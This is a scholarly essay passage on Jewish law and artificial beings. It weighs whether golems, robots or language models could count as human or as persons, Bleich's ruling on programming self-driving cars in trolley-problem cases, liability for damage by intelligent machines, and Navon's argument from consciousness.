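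In note 47 Bleich considers why a golem might not be human. If the only reason is that it lacks a human soul, it could still be an animal. But if the reason is that it has no human parents, it should not be an animal either, because it has no animal parents. Bleich does not say so, but lack of parents was probably not Azulai and Emden's reason for denying that the golem is human, since they classed it with animals. That makes it somewhat more likely that they would have accepted a golem that could reason, as note 66 suggests.

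Note 72 discusses a passage in the Palestinian Talmud (Niddah 3:2) that seems to make reason the test of who is human, even for the children of human mothers. Its first question is whether a creature with a human body and an animal's face that is reading from the Torah could be told to come and be slaughtered. Its second is whether a creature with an animal's body and a human face that is plowing a field could be told to marry a dead brother's widow. On the surface, the first creature is human because it can read, and the second is an animal because it does an animal's work.

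Bleich rejects this reading. He follows an eighteenth-century commentary, *Pnei Mosheh*, in taking both questions as deliberately absurd, because such creatures could not live long enough for either question to arise. Their survival mattered because the rabbis were debating whether the mother had the ritual impurity that follows childbirth. Rosenfeld instead finds the absurdity in calling an animal human because of its face. Even if Bleich is right, he has shown only that this text does not make reason the test for creatures born to women, and the text does not discuss beings with no mother.

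### Whether human descent is necessary

Bleich gives good evidence that human descent is enough to make a being human. Descent cannot be the only way to be human, though, even if that might seem to follow from his statement that birth, not distinguishing characteristics, determines a creature's species. A rule that passes status from parent to child needs a first parent who already has it. Adam had no parents, and on Bleich's own account the first humans were human because of attributes they received at Creation.

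Bleich never argues that every human being except Adam, whom God made directly, must descend from Adam. That rule would exclude all machines, but it would also require him to reject Zadok, Maharsha and Leiner, who all allow that a being made from dust could be human. He does not use it in note 66 either, where it would have given him an easy answer, since a golem with reason still has no human parents.

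John Loike and Moshe Tendler explicitly make descent optional. According to Perlow's *Defining the Human Species*, they count a being as human if it formed within or was born from a human, has moral intelligence, or can have offspring with a human. Perlow discusses an ape with human reproductive organs, which might qualify because it could have a child with a human. Under Bleich's descent rule it would still be an ape, because its mother was one.

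### A talking robot and a language model

Bleich does not discuss robots or computers in the article, so the following applications are inference.

A clone is the *yozei* of a human being because it comes from human tissue. A robot with a humanlike body that can hold a conversation is made by people but not from human tissue, so the descent rule does not establish that it is human. The rule does not exclude the robot either, because Bleich has not shown that descent is necessary for being human.

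The golem authorities would probably disagree about a robot that seemed intelligent. Emden called Rava's man an animal because he had no intelligence, so such a robot might fall outside his reasoning. Zadok did not require speech, but he was writing about a living man whom a righteous Jew had made by mystical means, which is very different from a factory product. Rosen excluded the golem because of its supernatural origin. Rosenfeld points out that this objection would not apply to something made by natural means, although that would not make the robot alive.

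Note 47 implies that a rabbi who excluded the robot because it has no human parents could not then treat it as an animal, so the laws against cruelty to animals would not protect it. An article in Jewish Link (2025) argues that people may still be forbidden to harm a reasoning machine, even one that is not human, because society would otherwise become chaotic and immoral.

For Maharsha and Leiner, the robot's status depends on whether its speech is the kind they meant. In note 36 Bleich describes the human soul as a real entity that is either the rational faculty or its source, though he adds that some kabbalists separate speech from reason. If speech matters because it comes from a rational soul, producing words is not enough. Rosenfeld makes this point about parrots, citing Rashi, who pairs speech with intelligence. He still thinks a robot might qualify if no questioner could ever tell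 it from a person, since it could have answered Zeira. Abraham, an Israeli rabbi who lectures on the nature of intelligence, would require more, because he argues that intelligence is not just a successful result and that judgment requires consciousness.

Zeira's behavior gives Rosenfeld some support, because Zeira had little reason to speak to the man if an answer would have shown nothing. Leiner's distinction counts against Rosenfeld, because if a mute person can have the power of speech without producing words, a machine might produce words without having that power. Chaim Joseph David Azulai held that human beings can never give a golem the power of reason, so he could dismiss even a perfect conversation as imitation.

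A language model with no body is harder to fit into this literature. Jewish Vues notes that a golem is a physical construct while AI is code. Rava's man moved about and, according to Maharsha, had an animal's vitality but no speech. A language model can converse but has no limb or organ that could show vital motion. Maharsha and Leiner look for speech in a creature that already has some kind of life, and neither claims that speech would be enough without it.

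Rosenfeld thought it conceivable that even an intelligent computer could be human. He reasoned that a child of human parents is human whatever its shape, so if being made by humans can replace having human parents, a machine's shape should not matter either. But the deformed boy in Fleckeles's ruling was human because of his parents, and a computer has none. Rosenfeld's case therefore depends on treating manufacture as a form of parentage. His main support is Ashkenazi's comparison of the golem to an adopted orphan, but Ashkenazi still ruled that the golem could not join the minyan.

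## Machines in the writing of Bleich and other Orthodox authors

In "Autonomous Automobiles and the Trolley Problem," a 2019 article in *Tradition*, Bleich considers a self-driving car that will kill five pedestrians unless it swerves and kills a bystander. He asks whether its programmers may instruct it to swerve.

### Programming a self-driving car

Abraham Isaiah Karelitz, known as Hazon Ish, discussed a similar case before the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. Someone shoots an arrow at a crowd, and a bystander can deflect it so that it kills one other person instead. Hazon Ish thought deflecting it might count as rescue, but he saw that the bystander would be killing someone directly, and he left the question open. In *Self Driving Cars*, a series of articles for students, Jachter repeats a report that the question came from a Haifa taxi driver who had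 steered away from a group and into one person after his brakes failed.

Bleich requires a driver in this position to do nothing, even if more people die. In 2010 he applied the same rule to the plane that hijackers flew into the Pentagon, and concluded that shooting it down would have been forbidden because it would have taken the passengers' last moments of life. According to Jachter, he doesn't relax the rule when the one victim would have died anyway, or when the person who could deflect the arrow is the one who shot it.

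Bleich draws his proof for the archer from the laws of the Sabbath. Someone who sticks dough to an oven wall on the Sabbath has not yet broken biblical law, because baking is complete only when a crust forms, but removing the dough would break a rabbinic rule. Tosafot suggest that a person who obeys the rabbis and leaves the dough alone is not guilty of baking, and Bleich infers that an archer who stays still is not guilty of murder. Jachter objects that Tosafot are explaining a possibility the Talmud goes on to reject, which makes the passage a weak basis for a ruling about homicide. The Talmud concludes that the person should remove the dough.

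Bleich thinks the programmer's position is different because the programmer acts before there is an accident or a victim. Bleich relies on Moshe Isserles, whose glosses accompany the Shulhan Arukh. Isserles rules that a farmer whose field has flooded may not divert the water onto a neighbor's land, but may build a barrier before the flood arrives, even though the neighbor's field will flood instead. A later responsum allows a third party to take such precautions too.

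Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, quotes Bleich's conclusion that a self-driving car may be programmed to save the larger number of people. Bleich reasons that the programmer performs no act that leads to a death, takes no part in setting the car in motion, and is planning the rescue of people who may someday be in danger.

A car built to Bleich's specifications would count lives when choosing among strangers, but it would put its owner ahead of a busload of passengers. Bleich imagines a car on a narrow cliff road when a bus comes around the bend in the car's lane, so that the car must either hit the bus or drive off the cliff. If programming is an act of rescue, Rabbi Akiva's rule that one's own life comes first applies to it, and a buyer may insist that the car protect its owner.

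Yona Reiss, who heads the rabbinical court in Chicago, is not persuaded. Jachter reports that Reiss doubts a ruling about flooded fields can be applied to decisions about who lives and who dies. Reiss also imagines a farmer who installs a system that automatically diverts water onto a neighbor's land once the water has entered his own. The farmer may not divert the water by hand at that point, so it seems wrong to install a system that will do it. Reiss thinks a program that steers into a bystander is like that system.

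This is a strong objection, because the barrier in Isserles's ruling keeps the water out, while the car redirects the danger once the emergency has begun. Yosef Sprung, an Israeli rabbi who has written on self-driving cars, offers a possible answer: programmers deal only with a "statistical man" whose chances of survival they are trying to improve, never with actual people. That explains why everyone might welcome the program before knowing who will be the bystander. But Reiss's farmer might also install the system before knowing whose land will flood, and it would still do something the farmer is not allowed to do.

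In Bleich's conclusion, the car has no standing of its own. He assigns the duties to the programmer, says the operator is powerless to intervene, and weighs only people's lives. His argument seems to depend on the car's lack of standing. If the ban on murder applied to the car itself, the car would be in the driver's position and would have to stay on course, and the programmer would have instructed it to kill.

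### Damage by an intelligent machine

Grossman, a rabbi who has served as a judge in religious courts, considers what would change if a machine had human-level intelligence. Under halakhah, an owner pays for damage by an ox but not for damage by a slave. The Mishnah (Yadayim 4:7) records that the Sadducees, a rival sect, found this absurd, since a master is more responsible for a slave's conduct than for an ox's. The Pharisees answered that a slave has intelligence and, if angry with the master, could burn down someone's grain to make the master pay.

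Grossman argues that an intelligent machine could do the same, so its owner should not be liable either. He sees no technical basis for holding the maker liable once someone else owns the machine. The test is whether the machine can reason, and a court could apply it without deciding whether the machine is human.

If nobody has to pay, nobody has a financial reason to make the machine safe. Grossman therefore considers whether rabbis could impose liability for the sake of public order. He cites Mendel Shafran, an Israeli rabbinical judge who let a family sue a negligent obstetrician in secular court for more than halakhah would award. Shafran's reason was that doctors could otherwise be careless with observant patients. Some authorities refuse to extend such penalties beyond the cases in the Talmud. Bleich's method would allow rabbis to enact a new rule within their limited powers, but not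 to read one into existing law just because the result would be safer.

Sprung and a colleague exempt the operators of cars now on the road from liability as long as the authorities consider the car safe, because the operator is not at fault. Grossman is unsure about this. Nahmanides, the thirteenth-century Spanish authority, held people liable for damage even when an extraordinary wind had blown them off a roof.

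### From the golem to artificial intelligence

Rosenfeld applied the golem literature to robots in 1966, thirty-two years before Bleich's survey appeared in the same journal. His test for anyone with human parents is descent, which he applies in his later article even to a person who lacks human intelligence. His test for other beings is intelligence, with conversation as the evidence.

Teachers have since used Bleich's survey in the same way. A class sheet on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, opens with milestones in computing, such as a program's 2017 victory over professional poker players, and the question of when people should consider robots human. It then quotes Bleich's list of four views on the golem, followed by Loike and Tendler's three criteria for human status. The sheet leaves out note 66, the passage closest to the class's question, where Bleich discusses a golem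 that can reason.

Grossman also finds four positions, but he groups the authorities by whether they think a man-made being can have a human soul and human intelligence, while Bleich groups them by the golem's legal status. The first position Grossman describes is that of Moses Cordovero, a sixteenth-century kabbalist who thought it preposterous that a person could bring a soul down into a man-made body. Cordovero thought the golem had only "mere life," at about the level of an animal's.

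Grossman adds that Leiner thought a complete artificial man was possible only if the maker was perfectly righteous. The Talmud names four people who died without sin of their own, and Leiner believed people like them could have made one. Rava was a great man but not perfectly righteous, so his creature could not speak. By that standard, a team of engineers would be unlikely to make a human being, even if their machine talked well.

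Bleich and Grossman also read Zadok ha-Kohen differently. Bleich remarks that Zadok, "curiously," seems to accept that the golem is a Jew because a righteous Jew made it. Grossman reads Zadok as giving it the status of a non-Jew, and as discussing a Jewish golem only to work through the implications of Ashkenazi's suggestion. The difference would matter for a being that could be bound by commandments, since Jews have far more obligations under halakhah.

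Grossman also reports an addendum to Ashkenazi's responsum, in which Ashkenazi supports excluding the golem from a minyan by citing Cordovero's view that it has no soul. This is some evidence that Ashkenazi thought the golem was less than human, a point that Bleich leaves open. Grossman thinks the original responsum seems to assume that the golem was human.

Several authorities judge artificial animals by their origin. To defend Joseph's brothers against the charge of eating meat from living animals, the seventeenth-century kabbalist Isaiah Horowitz proposed that they had made the animals by mystical means, and that such animals do not need ritual slaughter. The nineteenth-century commentator Malbim held that the ban on mixing meat and milk does not apply to artificial animals. Zadok excluded them from sacrifice because the relevant verse refers to an animal that "is born."

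It is unclear whether these rulings would cover an organism made in a laboratory. Menachem Meiri wrote in the thirteenth century that creating living things without sexual reproduction could be a natural process and, if so, was permitted. Asher Weiss, a contemporary Israeli authority, finds this baffling because he thinks only God can create life. He quotes a midrash that the whole world could not give a soul to a gnat, but Grossman sides with Meiri and doubts that the midrash can settle the question. Bleich gives Meiri's rediscovered works very little legal weight, so he would probably not base a ruling on this passage.

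Grossman does not choose a test for artificial minds. He mentions the medieval philosopher Gersonides, who thought free will was inseparable from intelligence. On that view, a truly intelligent machine would have free will, though perhaps not human desires. He also quotes Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi who writes on ethics, as saying that nobody will ever create artificial intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence. Grossman finds no settled doctrine either way and expects that Jewish theology could accommodate such a machine if one appeared.

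Gil Student, an American rabbi who edits the website Torah Musings, doubts that the golem can settle the matter. In The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025), he draws examples from Bleich's book *Jewish Law and Contemporary Issues* but complains that none of the arguments meet the usual standards of halakhah, because they rest on stories that readers need not take literally, about a creature that nobody alive has seen. Joseph had also accused the brothers of improper conduct with women, and Horowitz suggested that the women were artificial. Student argues that if artificial beings have no protection, assaulting a lifelike robot would be perfectly moral, which he finds hard to believe.

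Student thinks the more useful question is how people should live alongside beings that fit no category. He compares them to the righteous dead who, according to Elchanan Wasserman, will return to life before the general resurrection and be exempt from the commandments. Student doubts that these people would be free to steal or kill. He borrows from Nissim Gaon, an eleventh-century Tunisian scholar, the idea that some laws bind anyone who can understand them, even without a command. If so, a reasoning machine might have a duty not to murder, and people might have a duty not to harm it.

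Student tentatively proposes reason as the test, which has the advantage of not requiring the machine to be human. But he protects the machine for the sake of social order, and Bleich would not accept such a policy argument as proof of what halakhah already requires.

### Broyde and the parentage of clones

Michael Broyde, a law professor at Emory University, calls Bleich his teacher but is more welcoming toward cloning, which Bleich opposes in nearly all cases. Broyde argues in *Cloning People*, a 1998 law review article, that cloning is no different from artificial insemination or surrogacy and that people who need it should have access to it. He has also lectured on hybrid animals, showing slides of a glowing kitten and a "geep," a cross between a goat and a sheep (eScienceCommons, 2011).

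Much of Broyde's *Cloning People and Jewish Law* concerns who belongs to a clone's family. He argues that the mother is the woman who gives birth, even if she is not genetically related to the child. To show that genes are not essential, he describes a woman born without ovaries who receives an ovary transplant as an infant and has a child twenty years later. He is convinced that she is the mother. He also reports Bleich's view that some authorities would recognize two mothers, in which case a woman who supplied the genetic material could be the second.

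Broyde considers a male genetic donor the father, but he refuses to call a female donor the father because he thinks halakhah reserves that role for men. Bleich treats a female genetic donor as a "father" when deciding an animal's species. They address different questions, but Broyde's rule would make it harder to extend parenthood to anyone who merely helps bring a being into existence.

Broyde's tests here are birth and genetic contribution, both forms of descent. He doesn't need a test of function or behavior to identify a clone's parents, since he assumes that a woman will carry every clone to term. A machine has neither a birth mother nor a genetic donor, so it has no parents under his argument. His argument therefore cannot support Rosenfeld's suggestion that someone might become a thing's parent by making it.

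Hebert, in *The Talmud and Self-Driving Cars*, describes a course Broyde taught at Stanford Law School in which Reiss spoke about the prohibition on murder and the duty to rescue. As in Bleich's article, the issue was whose life a car should protect.

### Navon on consciousness

Mois Navon, a philosopher at Bar-Ilan University, was one of the founding engineers of Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driving technology. In *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy* (2025), he argues that a machine with human-level consciousness would be a person.

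Navon begins with the statement in Genesis that God created human beings in the divine image. Commentators have identified that image with reason, free will, morality and several other traits. Navon treats these as powers of the human soul, so he concludes that having a human soul is what makes someone a person. He notes that modern philosophers use "mind" where earlier writers used "soul," and he identifies the human soul with human-level consciousness.

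Next he distinguishes persons from human beings. A human being needs a human body as well as a human soul. Birth from a human mother and the ability to have a child with a human are each evidence of both. Moral intelligence, the second of Loike and Tendler's criteria, is evidence only of the soul. A machine that had it would therefore be a person of another species. It would be responsible for its actions, and people would have to treat it as they treat one another, but it could not marry a human being.

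Navon does not think conversation can prove that a machine is conscious, because language models can already converse. This makes it harder to explain why Rabbi Zeira spoke to Rava's man. Navon suggests that Zeira either could somehow perceive whether the man had the inner power of speech, or already knew what the man was and was only making sure. The second explanation is close to Bleich's reading.

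The weakest step in Navon's argument is from soul to consciousness. Navon grants that a permanently comatose person still has a human soul, because a human mother gave birth to that person. So a soul can be present without consciousness, and the two cannot be the same thing. Consciousness might still be good evidence of a soul, but Navon would need to explain why this holds for a machine, which has no mother and no human body.

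Navon also makes Bleich sound more certain than he was. In note 66, Bleich called it only possible that the authorities who reject the golem would accept one with reason. Navon cites this note and concludes that they "would agree" that anything with a human soul is a person. His conclusion also replaces reason with a soul, which matters because a machine might reason well without having any experiences.

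Navon's first step does not follow from Bleich's premises. Bleich's denial that consciousness is a sign of life concerns dying patients, so it neither refutes nor supports Navon. Bleich also asks whether a being is human, and has no separate category of nonhuman persons whom the law of homicide protects. He could reach a similar result if a being with reason counted as human, which note 66 leaves open. He would still have to ask whether the machine was alive, which Navon's argument does not address.

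### Stringency in cases of doubt

Navon admits that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is conscious. In such cases he applies the rule that doubts about biblical law are resolved strictly. He argues that if there is reasonable doubt about whether a machine has human-level consciousness, people must treat it as a full person, because otherwise they might be committing murder or inflicting forbidden pain.

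Bleich accepts the rule, and in his own sources it applies broadly when life is at stake. The rescuers at the collapsed building must dig on the Sabbath even if they are also unsure whether anyone is inside (Mishnah Yoma 8:7). A defender of Navon could argue that a possibly conscious machine deserves the same caution.

But the rescuers' doubts are about facts. They know that anyone alive under the rubble would be human and that they would have to save them. With a machine, there is a factual doubt about whether it is conscious and also a legal doubt about whether consciousness would make it a person. Navon applies the rule to the factual doubt because he believes he has resolved the legal one. Someone who follows Bleich has not resolved the legal doubt, and would first have to decide whether the legal argument is strong enough to create a real doubt.

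Even if it is, the rule doesn't provide "full personhood", because strictness applies to one law at a time. The Mishnah discusses the *koy*, an animal that might be wild or domestic. Its fat is forbidden, like a domestic animal's, and its blood must be covered after slaughter, like a wild animal's. Similarly, if a machine's status is in doubt, people could be forbidden to destroy it without being allowed to count it to complete a minyan.

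The rule also gives little guidance when a machine and a human being cannot both be saved. Being strict about the machine would then mean abandoning someone who is certainly a person. Navon warns against sacrificing human beings for humanoid machines, but he presents this as a danger of treating mindless machines as persons. The same choice could arise with a machine whose consciousness is in doubt.

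Navon thinks there are limits on how people may treat machines, even machines without minds. The Torah forbids priests to climb to the altar on steps, and a rabbinic commentary explains that this would be disrespectful to the stones. Stones cannot take offense, so the purpose is to teach people to respect one another. Navon applies the same reasoning to humanlike machines. The duty to treat them with respect depends on how they look and behave, and it protects the character of the people who use them.
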